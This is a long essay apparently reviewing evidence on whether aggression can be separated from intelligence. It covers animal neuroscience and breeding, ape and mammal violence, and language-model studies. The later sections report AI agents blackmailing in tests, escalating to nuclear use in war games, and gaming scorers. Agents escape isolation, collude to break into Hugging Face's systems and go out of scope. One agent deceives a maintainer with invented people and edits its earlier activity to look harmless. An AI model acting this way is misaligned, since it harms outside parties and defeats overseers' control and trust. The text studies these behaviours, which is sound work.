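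Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011), in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, instead used light to stimulate the VMHvl (the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus), a patch less than a millimetre long. A virus made the cells there produce a light-sensitive protein, and an optical fibre delivered the light. Male mice rarely attack females or castrated males, but 11 of 16 did so within four or five seconds of the light coming on. With the light on, two of eight attacked a motionless inflated glove, and six attacked it when somebody moved it. Mice alone in their cages only explored a little. When the researchers treated the surrounding tissue instead, light produced no attacks unless the virus had spread into the VMHvl.

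Cells that can start an attack when artificially stimulated may not be the ones that start natural attacks, so the team also silenced them. In 33 males, they added a channel to the cells that stops them from firing when the animal receives the drug ivermectin. The treated mice took longer to attack and fought for less time, and a quarter of them never attacked. They balanced on a rotating rod and mounted females as well as they had before. Eight days later their aggression had returned, and a second dose reduced it again.

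This is strong evidence that aggression can fall without harm to movement or mating. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because the researchers didn't test memory or problem-solving, and most of the mice still attacked.

Later work has found that some of the cells affect sexual behavior as well as aggression. De Moura Oliveira, Bodea and Bakker (2025), in *Ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl) nNOS neurons regulate social behaviors in a sex-specific manner*, destroyed about two-thirds of one cell type in the same patch. Only 40% of the treated males attacked in at least one of three tests, compared with all of the untreated males. The treated males still preferred another mouse to an object, but they no longer preferred a receptive female to a male, and they mated less in a long test. In females, the same damage left aggression unchanged and almost abolished sexual receptivity. Deleting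 the equivalent cells from an emulated man might therefore change his sexual behavior as well as his aggression.

Removing aggression can also bring out friendlier behaviour. In *Uncovering hidden prosocial behaviors underlying aggression motivation in mice and young children* (2024), researchers destroyed part of the medial amygdala, which helps drive the hypothalamic attack cells. The mice almost stopped fighting, and they groomed and investigated other mice more than untreated animals did.

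Evidence from mice offers some support for Hinton's idea of giving machines a maternal instinct, since caring for young may not require attacking outsiders. Mouse mothers often attack strangers near the nest, and *Maternal aggression driven by the transient mobilisation of a dormant hormone-sensitive circuit* (2025) traces this to a group of hypothalamic cells that become unusually excitable in nursing mothers. Some nursing mothers weren't aggressive, and their cells were less active.

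### Why anger lasts

People can stay angry after an insult is over. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, looked for the mechanism in mice. A mouse's head had to be held still under their microscope, which makes fighting impossible, so they had the mouse watch another mouse attack. Many of the VMHvl cells that are active when a mouse fights also respond when it watches a fight.

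The researchers then took the other mice away and stimulated five chosen cells for two seconds at a time, with 20-second gaps. Activity in the wider group rose with each of the first three pulses and faded only slowly in between. When they stimulated five cells of another type, the activity died away after every pulse. The first group stays roughly at the level of activity it has reached, which mathematicians call a line attractor. The mice showed no outward change, so the idea that the rising activity was a rising readiness to fight is an inference.

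A computer model fitted to the recordings responded similarly to the same pulses, which is about as close as anyone has come to emulating part of an aggression circuit. But the model is a statistical summary of the cells' activity, not a copy of the cells. When the team built a more mechanistic network, the best match needed dense connections and slow chemical signalling. A mouse emulated from its wiring alone, without that signalling, might become aggressive and calm down again within a second.

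### Breeding for tameness

Animal breeders have been separating aggression from other abilities for thousands of years, and Soviet researchers did it under controlled conditions. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, they began in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. In each generation they bred only the animals that responded to people with friendly behaviour such as whining and tail-wagging, roughly 5% of males and 20% of females. Most of the original foxes had been fearful, aggressive or both, according to *Human Social Evolution*. Within several generations their descendants approached people willingly and had less active stress-hormone systems. *A Principal Components Analysis and Functional Annotation of Differentially Expressed Genes* describes how researchers later repeated the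 work with mink and rats.

The animals don't seem to have lost intelligence as they became tamer. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025) concludes from comparisons across species that domestication has changed cognitive abilities only marginally. It mostly changes how much provocation an animal needs before it reacts. Domestic pigs are calmer with strangers than wild pigs, but still want to build nests. By the same reasoning, a tame fox probably still knows how to bite but needs more provocation to do it.

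The foxes were not wild at the start, since their ancestors had lived on farms for about 50 years, some of them in Canada. *Fear and Foxes* also calls the evidence for a "domestication syndrome", the floppy ears and curly tails said to accompany tameness, problematic. Neither point casts much doubt on the change in temper. A bigger limitation is that the breeders selected for behaviour towards people and weren't trying to stop the foxes from fighting each other.

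### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Writers who think high intelligence is compatible with peace often point to bonobos. They are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, and have a reputation for settling disputes with sex. Chimpanzees sometimes gang up to kill members of their own or neighbouring groups, and they kill infants. Nobody has yet reported either kind of killing within bonobo groups.

For everyday aggression, however, *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) found no overall difference between the species in 22 zoo groups containing 101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos. The study recorded 3,243 aggressive acts, from charges to bites, and found no overall difference even when it counted only acts involving physical contact. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than female chimpanzees, while male and female bonobos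 were about equally aggressive. Bonobo females attacked males more than chimpanzee females did. Aggression varied widely between groups, and bonobos made up two of the three most aggressive groups and two of the three least aggressive.

Studies of wild apes disagree on whether chimpanzees are more aggressive than bonobos. Male bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were about three times as aggressive as male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. In another study, chimpanzees at Kalinzu in Uganda showed more physical aggression than bonobos at Wamba. Each comparison covered fewer than 30 males, so the results may depend on which groups the researchers watched. Zoos allow a larger and more even comparison, but zoo apes never meet rival groups, and many of the worst chimpanzee attacks happen during such encounters.

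Bonobos are clever and aggressive, but they suggest that an ape can be both without joining in organised killing, assuming that the two species are about equally able to plan.

### How often mammals kill their own kind

A wider comparison across mammals can show whether human violence is unusual for an animal with our ancestry. In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and calculated the percentage of deaths in each that were caused by members of the same species, including infanticide and, in humans, war and execution. They then used the mammal family tree to estimate this percentage for extinct ancestors and to predict it for humans from our relatives.

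| Animals | Deaths caused by their own species |
|---|---|
| Mammals, average across the species studied | 0.30% |
| Ancestors near the origin of primates, estimated | 2.3% |
| Ancestral ape, estimated | 1.8% |
| Humans, predicted from the family tree | 2.0% |

The prediction for humans is nearly seven times the mammal average and roughly matches what the researchers found for prehistoric bands and tribes. That supports the claim that human brains inherit a tendency toward violence. But rates of killing often differed between related species, and killing was more common in social, territorial animals. It was uncommon among whales, some of which have very large brains. Gómez and colleagues didn't measure intelligence, so this is only suggestive.

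Rates of violent death among humans also changed greatly without any comparable change in human brains. Violent death was more common in chiefdoms than the family tree predicts and less common in states, which the researchers connect with the state's monopoly on legitimate force. The records for any one period vary widely and often consist only of skeletons, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Still, the difference between chiefdoms and states suggests that people with the same kind of brain can be several times more or less deadly under different institutions.

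None of these figures separates a killing in a rage from an ambush.

### The cortex restrains attacks and helps to direct them

Hawkins's plan to copy the neocortex without the older brain assumes that the two are fairly separate. The idea resembles the "triune brain" that the neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed in the 1960s, which has a reptile's brain at the bottom, an early mammal's above it and a thinking cortex on top. Neuroscientists who compare species have since rejected this picture. Reptiles' brains have the same main divisions as mammals', including a counterpart of the cortex, and evolution modified old and new parts together. Activity in the old and new parts is also less distinct than MacLean's scheme implies. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023) reports a pattern of activity that Nair and colleagues didn't expect to find in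 the hypothalamus, because it was known from areas involved in decisions and mapping space.

The forebrain, which includes the cortex, normally holds attacks back. Falkner and Lin describe old experiments in which surgeons cut off cats' forebrains but left the hypothalamus in place. The cats showed what researchers called "sham rage" without provocation. A cut behind the hypothalamus eliminated this response.

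Much of the evidence in people concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman, became rude and impatient after an iron rod destroyed part of his frontal lobes in 1848. Brain scans have since shown less grey matter in this area in some impulsive and violent people. Gage is a single case, and the scans can't show whether the reduced grey matter came before the behaviour. Together with the evidence from cats, though, these findings make it likely that a copy with a damaged frontal cortex would be more dangerous than the original.

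The orbitofrontal cortex can also promote aggression. In *Traumatic stress recruits an excitatory orbitofrontal–amygdala pathway to drive maladaptive aggression*, Aholt, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave isolated male mice 15 electric shocks to the feet over 90 minutes, which made them more aggressive towards a stranger a week later. The shocks activated cells that run from the orbitofrontal cortex to the medial amygdala and excite it. When the researchers silenced these cells during the shocks, the mice did not become more aggressive later and remained as sociable as before. If the orbitofrontal cortex only restrained aggression, silencing these cells should have made the mice more aggressive.

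Other brain systems also contribute to attacks. In *Stress induces distinct social behavior states encoded by the ventral hippocampus* (2025), silencing part of the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory, reduced fighting after foot shocks. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (2025) reports that hunger cells can lead female mice to attack pups, perhaps by inhibiting the circuits for parenting. A designer who copied only the systems for memory and hunger wouldn't copy aggression with them, but no single part of the brain contains all of aggression.

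### Hot and cold aggression

The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks people have misjudged human violence by treating two kinds of aggression as one. Compared with chimpanzees, he argues, humans have very little reactive aggression (a hundred strangers can sit on a plane for hours without a fight) and a great deal of proactive aggression (people can spend months planning a war).

His explanation is that our ancestors domesticated themselves. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019), he starts from a society like that of most group-living primates, in which the top male wins his place by beating the others one at a time. According to the summary of the rest of the theory in *Honor in the Wild*, better self-control allowed weaker individuals to work together and expel or execute the bullies. Over many generations this removed hot-tempered men. But the executions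 were planned attacks, so the self-control that reduced reactive aggression also made people better at planned aggression.

Wrangham also considers bonobos self-domesticated, but Bryon and colleagues found that male bonobos are about as aggressive as male chimpanzees, which counts against that. His account of human prehistory is hard to test directly, but the distinction between the two kinds of aggression doesn't depend on it. *Maladaptive Aggression* reports that the two differ in bodily arousal and in the brain circuits involved, though they overlap.

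Some psychologists think the division between reactive and proactive aggression is too neat. A man who spends a month planning to kill somebody who humiliated him is being both. The mouse work partly supports them. *Aggression Unleashed* (2024) reports that the VMHvl also governs the actions an animal takes to seek out a fight. The cells that motivate angry attacks probably also motivate at least some planned ones.

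Reactive aggression looks separable from intelligence, because experimenters can reduce it in mice, and breeders in foxes, apparently without making the animals less intelligent. There seems to be no comparable way to remove proactive aggression while keeping general intelligence, because such aggression requires the ability to predict what a victim will do, choose a time and wait. A machine without those abilities would be no use for running a business or playing chess.

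As Pinker would point out, the ability to plan an attack is not a reason to attack. Any capable machine would have that ability, but whether it had a reason to attack would depend on how people made it.

### Copies, designs and language models

A faithful whole brain emulation would include the person's hypothalamus and therefore their temper. Its operators might be able to turn down the human equivalent of the VMHvl, and could restore a saved copy if the change went badly, but the emulation would still be able to plan an attack. The mouse results suggest that the change would often work only partly and might disturb the person's sexual or social life.

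Designers of brain-inspired AI have the best chance of leaving out reactive aggression, because they can choose not to build anything like the attack cells. A machine based on the neocortex alone wouldn't become enraged by a harmless object such as a moving glove. But like other partial copies, it might also lack sympathy.

Language models have no hypothalamus or hormones, so animal experiments provide little evidence about whether they would respond to a provocation as the people in their training text do. The fox experiment loosely resembles the models' later training, since in both cases people select for friendly conduct without knowing much about the mechanisms that produce it. However, a model may be able to work out that friendly conduct is being selected for and act accordingly, which a fox presumably can't do.

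### An experiment that would help

Nearly all the mouse experiments above measure attacks on an intruder or a stranger, which tests reactive aggression well but proactive aggression poorly. A better test of proactive aggression would give the animal a practical reason to attack. Researchers could train rats to get food by waiting for the right moment to drive a rival away from a lever. A second group would learn an equally difficult task that involved moving an object instead of a rival. The researchers would then silence the VMHvl in both groups.

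If the rats stopped attacking the rival but could still move the object, even calculated attacks would seem to need the old attack circuit, and leaving that circuit out of a machine would be more reassuring than it is now. If they still attacked for food but no longer fought intruders in their home cage, the two kinds of aggression would be separable, as Wrangham's distinction suggests. This second result would be more informative about machines, because rats have very limited ability to plan, and if they can attack for gain without the circuit, that suggests a much better planner could too.

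Emulation would eventually allow a cleaner experiment. Researchers could copy one emulated mouse, delete the attack cells in half of the copies, and give every copy the same rivals and food. Until somebody emulates a mouse, they could run a cruder test with simple artificial agents that plan and compete for resources. They would connect a model of the hypothalamic circuit, like the one Vinograd and colleagues fitted, to only some of the agents. If the agents without it still disabled their rivals whenever doing so increased their reward, the planning and the rewards would be causing the harm. The result would depend heavily on the rewards, so the researchers would need to vary them, and to test how large a penalty for harming a rival had to be to stop the attacks.

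## Whether AI systems trained on human writing behave aggressively

A language model has no attack cells that researchers can stimulate, so evidence about its aggression must come mostly from its behavior. Some of that evidence looks worrying. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in a fictional firm, and Fortune (2025) reported that they resorted to blackmail when their goals or existence came under threat.

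A person who blackmailed a colleague to keep a job would probably be frightened or resentful. A model that did the same may have learned something from human writing that works like fear or resentment, as the inheritance argument predicts. It may instead be playing a role from the many stories in which a machine turns on the people who try to switch it off, or it may have identified blackmail as the best way to finish its assigned task.

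Researchers can separate these explanations, at least roughly, by changing one thing and seeing whether the harm falls.

| Explanation | What should reduce the harm if it is right |
|---|---|
| Inherited human motives | Weakening whatever works like the emotion inside the model |
| Acting out a hostile character | Changing what the training text says about AI, even if all the human violence stays in |
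| Harm as a means to an assigned goal | Giving the model an honest way to succeed, or a goal that harm doesn't serve |

More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a model might use blackmail only when it serves a goal, but still have learned the tactic from a film.

### Nuclear war games

War games show whether a model will use violence when its job seems to call for it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself.

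Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it would do, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers to rank their severity. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

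The models readily used nuclear weapons in the games. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels of violence. Tactical weapons are smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, and a strategic war is a full nuclear exchange.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
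| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice. In his main text, Payne attributes both of these cases to simulated accidents that worsened an already extreme choice, though some of his footnotes describe them as the model's own decision.

In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting positions, which they chose 6.9% of the time. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

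This play is violent, but it doesn't look much like anger, since the models wrote about territory, credibility and time. GPT-5.2 described one of its late nuclear attacks as "strictly limited to military targets". Its behaviour also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical weapons 17% of the time and lost to every other model it played. With one, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them, but the pattern is what we would expect from Carlsmith's calculation, because a side that is about to lose anyway gives up little by gambling.

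The models were also playing roles that Payne had written for them. He told them that one of the leaders was unpredictable, and in at least one scenario he told the model playing a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Making peace at once would not have fit these roles, so we can't infer much about the models' own temperament from how they behaved. This is only partly reassuring, because a defence ministry could give a model a similar briefing about a real crisis, and any resulting attack would be just as harmful if the model had been playing a role.

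A useful next step would be to keep the scenarios but change the goal, such as by scoring each leader on how many people are still alive at the end. If the models then made concessions, their earlier refusal would have come from how they understood the task. If they still refused, something in their training would be the more likely cause.

Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. But he cites a study in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) put models and national security experts through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by how the researchers framed the scenario. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had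 already found that several older models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts.

Other games bring out more cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each can do better by betraying a partner who cooperates. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of repeated dilemmas in 2025 and collected nearly 32,000 decisions from language models. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even among opponents who exploited them, and scored very poorly as a result. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative players and punished those who betrayed it. Anthropic's Claude adapted to each opponent.

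These differences count against a simple version of the inheritance argument. All three companies train their models on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it presumably the same. If that writing determined how aggressively a model behaves, the models should behave more alike than they do. Later training, or each company's choice of text, must account for much of the difference.

### Something like emotions

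The best evidence for inherited motives comes from a study of a model's internal activity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for internal counterparts of human emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling it. They recorded the activity inside the network as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This left a distinctive pattern for each emotion, such as fear or pride.

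The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. The pattern for "terrified" was stronger when a user claimed to feel great after taking 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol than when the dose was 1,000, although the two messages differed by only one digit. The patterns are also arranged roughly as psychologists arrange human emotions, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to intense.

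The researchers tested whether the patterns affect behaviour by strengthening them artificially. Before doing so, they asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and turned its choices into ratings like those of chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. The researchers also report that emotion patterns affect how often the model flatters users, cheats to earn a reward or resorts to blackmail.

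A model can therefore learn patterns from human writing that affect its behaviour in some of the ways an emotion would. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply any feeling. They think the patterns come from learning to predict what characters will do next.

But the patterns work quite differently from anger in an animal. The aggression cells that Vinograd and colleagues studied in mice stay active after the provocation has ended, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity of this kind for the assistant. The patterns follow whatever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, so the same one can become active for an angry user, an angry character in a story or the assistant itself. An insult might still affect the model later, because it can use earlier parts of the conversation, but the model doesn't seem to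 stay in a mood as a mouse does.

The model's ordinary responses also seem gentle. In one experiment, researchers compared the model's activity at the end of eight user messages with its activity just before it replied. The pattern for "loving" rose in every case. One message, about as close to an insult as any in the set, complained that the model's last answer had been useless and a waste of time. The model replied by thanking the user for being direct and accepting the criticism. A single polite reply is weak evidence, but a model that had inherited a human temper along with human language should be at least slightly provoked by such a complaint.

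These findings make it harder to tell whether a model has inherited a motive or is playing a character that has one. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), explains that training pushes a model to act like a character with human characteristics, and the assistant is one such character. If something like desperation leads the assistant to blackmail someone, the desperation has a real effect, but it may belong to the character the model is playing. A different character might then have different emotions. If the model had inherited a human temper, we would expect the same hostility whichever character it played.

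### Changing what the text says about AI

According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic thinks its Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail in a test mainly because it had learned from internet text that shows AI as evil and eager to preserve itself. The Next Web (2026) says the test resembled the opening of a story about such an AI, and the model continued it the way those stories usually go.

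In 2025 Anthropic's researchers had given a different explanation. Fortune quotes them saying that the models calculated blackmail to be "the optimal path", which makes it a means to a goal. The two explanations are compatible if the model used blackmail to pursue its goal but learned the method from stories. Anthropic also has an interest in blaming the internet, since it chose the training text and designed the test.

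Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained smaller language models from scratch and varied how much of the training text described AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about AI misbehaving made the models misbehave noticeably more. Extra documents about AI behaving well cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

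The result supports the view that the models were acting a part over the view that they simply inherited human aggression. The researchers changed the models' behaviour by adding documents about AI, without removing accounts of war and murder from the rest of the text. If the misbehaviour came directly from the human record, adding those documents shouldn't have made so much difference. The models had apparently learned how people behave and, separately, how an AI is expected to behave.

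The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The extra documents were synthetic, and misalignment covers more than aggression. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the blackmail by a much larger model came from science fiction. It does suggest that developers could reduce this sort of behaviour with little effort by training on more accounts of AI systems that behave decently. It also gives some support to the worry Mounk raised with Kaplan, that frightening stories about AI might help to bring about what they describe.

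Training on a narrow task can also change a model's apparent character. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained language models on computer code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. When the training examples presented the same code with a harmless reason for the flaws, such as use in a computer security class, the hostility mostly did not appear.

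That comparison is hard to explain as inherited anger, since nobody had provoked the models. The hostile answers also didn't help them write bad code. A better explanation is that the models inferred from the examples what sort of character to imitate. In human writing, somebody who secretly sabotages a customer's software is likely to behave badly in other ways, so the models gave hostile answers too.

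In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why narrow training makes a model's answers to some questions much worse than its answers to others. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before the training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The training seems to build on the model's existing tendencies, which fits the idea of a ready-made character. They also tried several training schedules for one narrow task, but none taught the task equally well while leaving the model better aligned overall.

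Giving a hostile answer to a question is very different from taking hostile action. The events of July 2026 are more useful evidence because the agents involved had access to real computers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing whether its agents could break into programs by using one specified flaw in each. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

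METR concluded that most of the agents focused more on the scorer, the program that would mark their work, than on the solutions to the test. Early reports, including one in The Decoder, had said the agents aimed to steal the solutions. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were seeking a way to pass anyway. METR used AI to examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that most had several reasons for joining.

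| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

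Nothing on the list involves a dislike of Hugging Face or of people. This isn't conclusive, because METR's staff had no time to check the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made them, was one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR worried that its summaries were too charitable. The other, an internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, was no longer available to question.

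The agents' actions support the same conclusion. Their interest in Hugging Face fell sharply once the attack had turned up nothing useful about the scorer, although many of the agents had also stopped running by then. One agent found that it could delete or restart the company's machines but held back on ethical grounds, whereas an attacker who wanted to hurt Hugging Face would have had reason to go ahead.

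So hostility wasn't needed to explain the attack. The agents were after information and did not set out to harm or subdue anyone, so by the definition of aggression used here, the attack was closer to burglary than to assault. But they knew they were doing something they shouldn't. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope of its work, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. METR found only one agent that refused to take part for ethical reasons. In about 1,300 records, it found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

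The attack was also pointless. The agents had already worked out the answers they needed, but believed the scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check the records, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

Agents given impossible tasks were in much the same position as GPT-5.2 when it was losing a war game with a time limit. They expected to fail if they followed the rules and had little to lose by breaking them, and some said almost exactly this. One agent with plenty of working time left agreed to end its run early, as an experiment for the others, after reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

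That agent's decision also looks like loyalty. Many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and several risked failing so that others could learn from the result. When one hesitated, another urged it to keep its promise because the information would save hundreds. People in a military unit or a strike committee might well behave the same way. The agents may have learned some of this behaviour from human writing, though a researcher told METR that they had also been trained to work together. In either case, they helped one another in ways that harmed Hugging Face.

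### The pressured maintainer

Later that month, an agent targeted a person during a computer security challenge run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. A maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, had to approve the code first. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve it. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

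The agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, spread over ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most as part of one agent's sustained effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

This comes closer to proactive aggression than the attack on Hugging Face did, because the agent planned to overcome a particular person's resistance and lied to that person to do it. But the agent need not have disliked the maintainer. According to AISI, it was trying to complete the challenge and the maintainer stood in the way. If the project had accepted changes automatically, the agent would have had no reason to deceive anyone.

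Mistakes in the instructions led agents in some runs to believe that they couldn't succeed within the limits of the test. In other runs, agents went outside the limits even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so an impossible task can't explain why they broke the rules. Training that rewards success, however the model achieves it, may have made the agents quick to try any route that looked promising.

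A model asked to behave like a hacker may also do what hackers do in the text it has read. Hackers often find it easier to fool a person than to get past a computer's security, and they have written a lot about how to fool people. In that sense, the agent inherited a method from people, not their aggression. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that the maintainer was real, or to what extent it thought the exercise was fictional. If it thought the maintainer was a character in the test, it acted recklessly toward a real person but didn't mean to deceive one.

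Both incidents happened in tests that asked the agents to attack software, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. AISI had also given its agents open internet access and hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. These conditions are very different from everyday uses such as writing a speech, and AISI has no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. But The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour by agents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to record such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, including what "motives" the agents had and how training produced them.

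## What the replacement of the Neanderthals shows

None of the agents in those incidents seems to have wanted to harm people. Supporters of the advantage argument say machines could displace us without wanting to, and they often cite the Neanderthals as a similar case. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for nearly 400,000 years and disappeared a few thousand years after modern humans settled there.

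Erik Hoel, who trained as a neuroscientist, compares companies that build intelligent machines to a tribe of Neanderthals who invite modern humans to their fire, expecting to learn better ways to hunt. The comparison comes from *I am Bing, and I am evil*, a February 2023 essay in The Intrinsic Perspective prompted by a Microsoft chatbot's erratic behaviour. Hoel counts nine human species alive 300,000 years ago, of which only ours is left, and thinks some small difference in intelligence or culture decided the outcome. He guesses that "after a bit of in-breeding we likely murdered the lot", but allows that there may have been no war and that our ancestors may simply have hunted better.

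In *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, kpurens points out that people have caused extinctions on every continent they have inhabited, mostly among large mammals that competed with them. A reader added that we have outlasted every other large-brained ape that walked upright in the past seven million years, and predicted that we would die out too if AI became "ecologically competitive" with us. Most of the large mammals are a poor comparison, because people hunted them for food. The Neanderthals are a better one, because they made tools, hunted the same animals as our ancestors and had brains about as large.

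### How long the two groups overlapped

*Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) dates the arrival of modern humans in Europe to more than 45,000 years ago. Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago, so the two groups overlapped for at least 5,000 years. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the overlap in north-western Europe to around 47,000 years ago. Even so, radiocarbon dates for bone tools suggest that the two groups may never have lived in Belgium at the same time.

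There were very few Neanderthals. Geneticists can estimate the size of a past population from how much the two copies of one person's genome differ, because small populations lose genetic variety. Sümer and colleagues give about two differences per 10,000 positions for Neanderthals and seven or eight for early modern humans in Europe. Geneticists usually estimate the whole Neanderthal population at a few thousand breeding adults, although the total number of people would have been larger. Li, Comi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans* that there were significantly fewer Neanderthals than geneticists had thought. Joshua Akey, one of the team, says in Princeton University's *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans* that the new estimates are 10 or 20% lower, and that Neanderthals had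 probably been close to extinction for a very long time.

The first modern humans in Europe were not obviously doing better than the Neanderthals. Sümer and colleagues studied the remains of six people from a cave at Ranis in Germany and one woman from Zlatý kůň in Czechia, who lived about 45,000 years ago. All seven belonged to one population of around 300, so small that two of the people at Ranis were the Czech woman's fifth- or sixth-degree relatives. This population seems to have left no descendants. An observer at the time would have found it hard to guess whether Neanderthals or modern humans would survive.

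### What the two groups exchanged

Neanderthals and modern humans had children together. In *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024) traced Neanderthal DNA in more than 300 modern human genomes from the past 50,000 years. They attribute the vast majority of it to one extended period of interbreeding between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Sümer and colleagues date this interbreeding to between 49,000 and 45,000 years ago.

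People outside Africa today have about 2% Neanderthal ancestry on average, with individuals ranging from 1 to 4%, according to *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026). The share may have been as high as 6 to 10% in the first few generations after interbreeding. It then fell quickly, probably because natural selection removed Neanderthal gene variants that were slightly harmful.

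Bossoms Mesa and colleagues count 16 Neanderthals from the past 50,000 years with usable DNA from the cell nucleus, and none had a recent modern human ancestor. By contrast, all 13 modern humans from Eurasia who lived more than 40,000 years ago and whose genomes are known had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. Perhaps mixed children usually grew up among modern humans, or were less likely to survive among Neanderthals. Or interbreeding may have affected only a few Neanderthal groups, none of which researchers have sampled.

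### The evidence of killing

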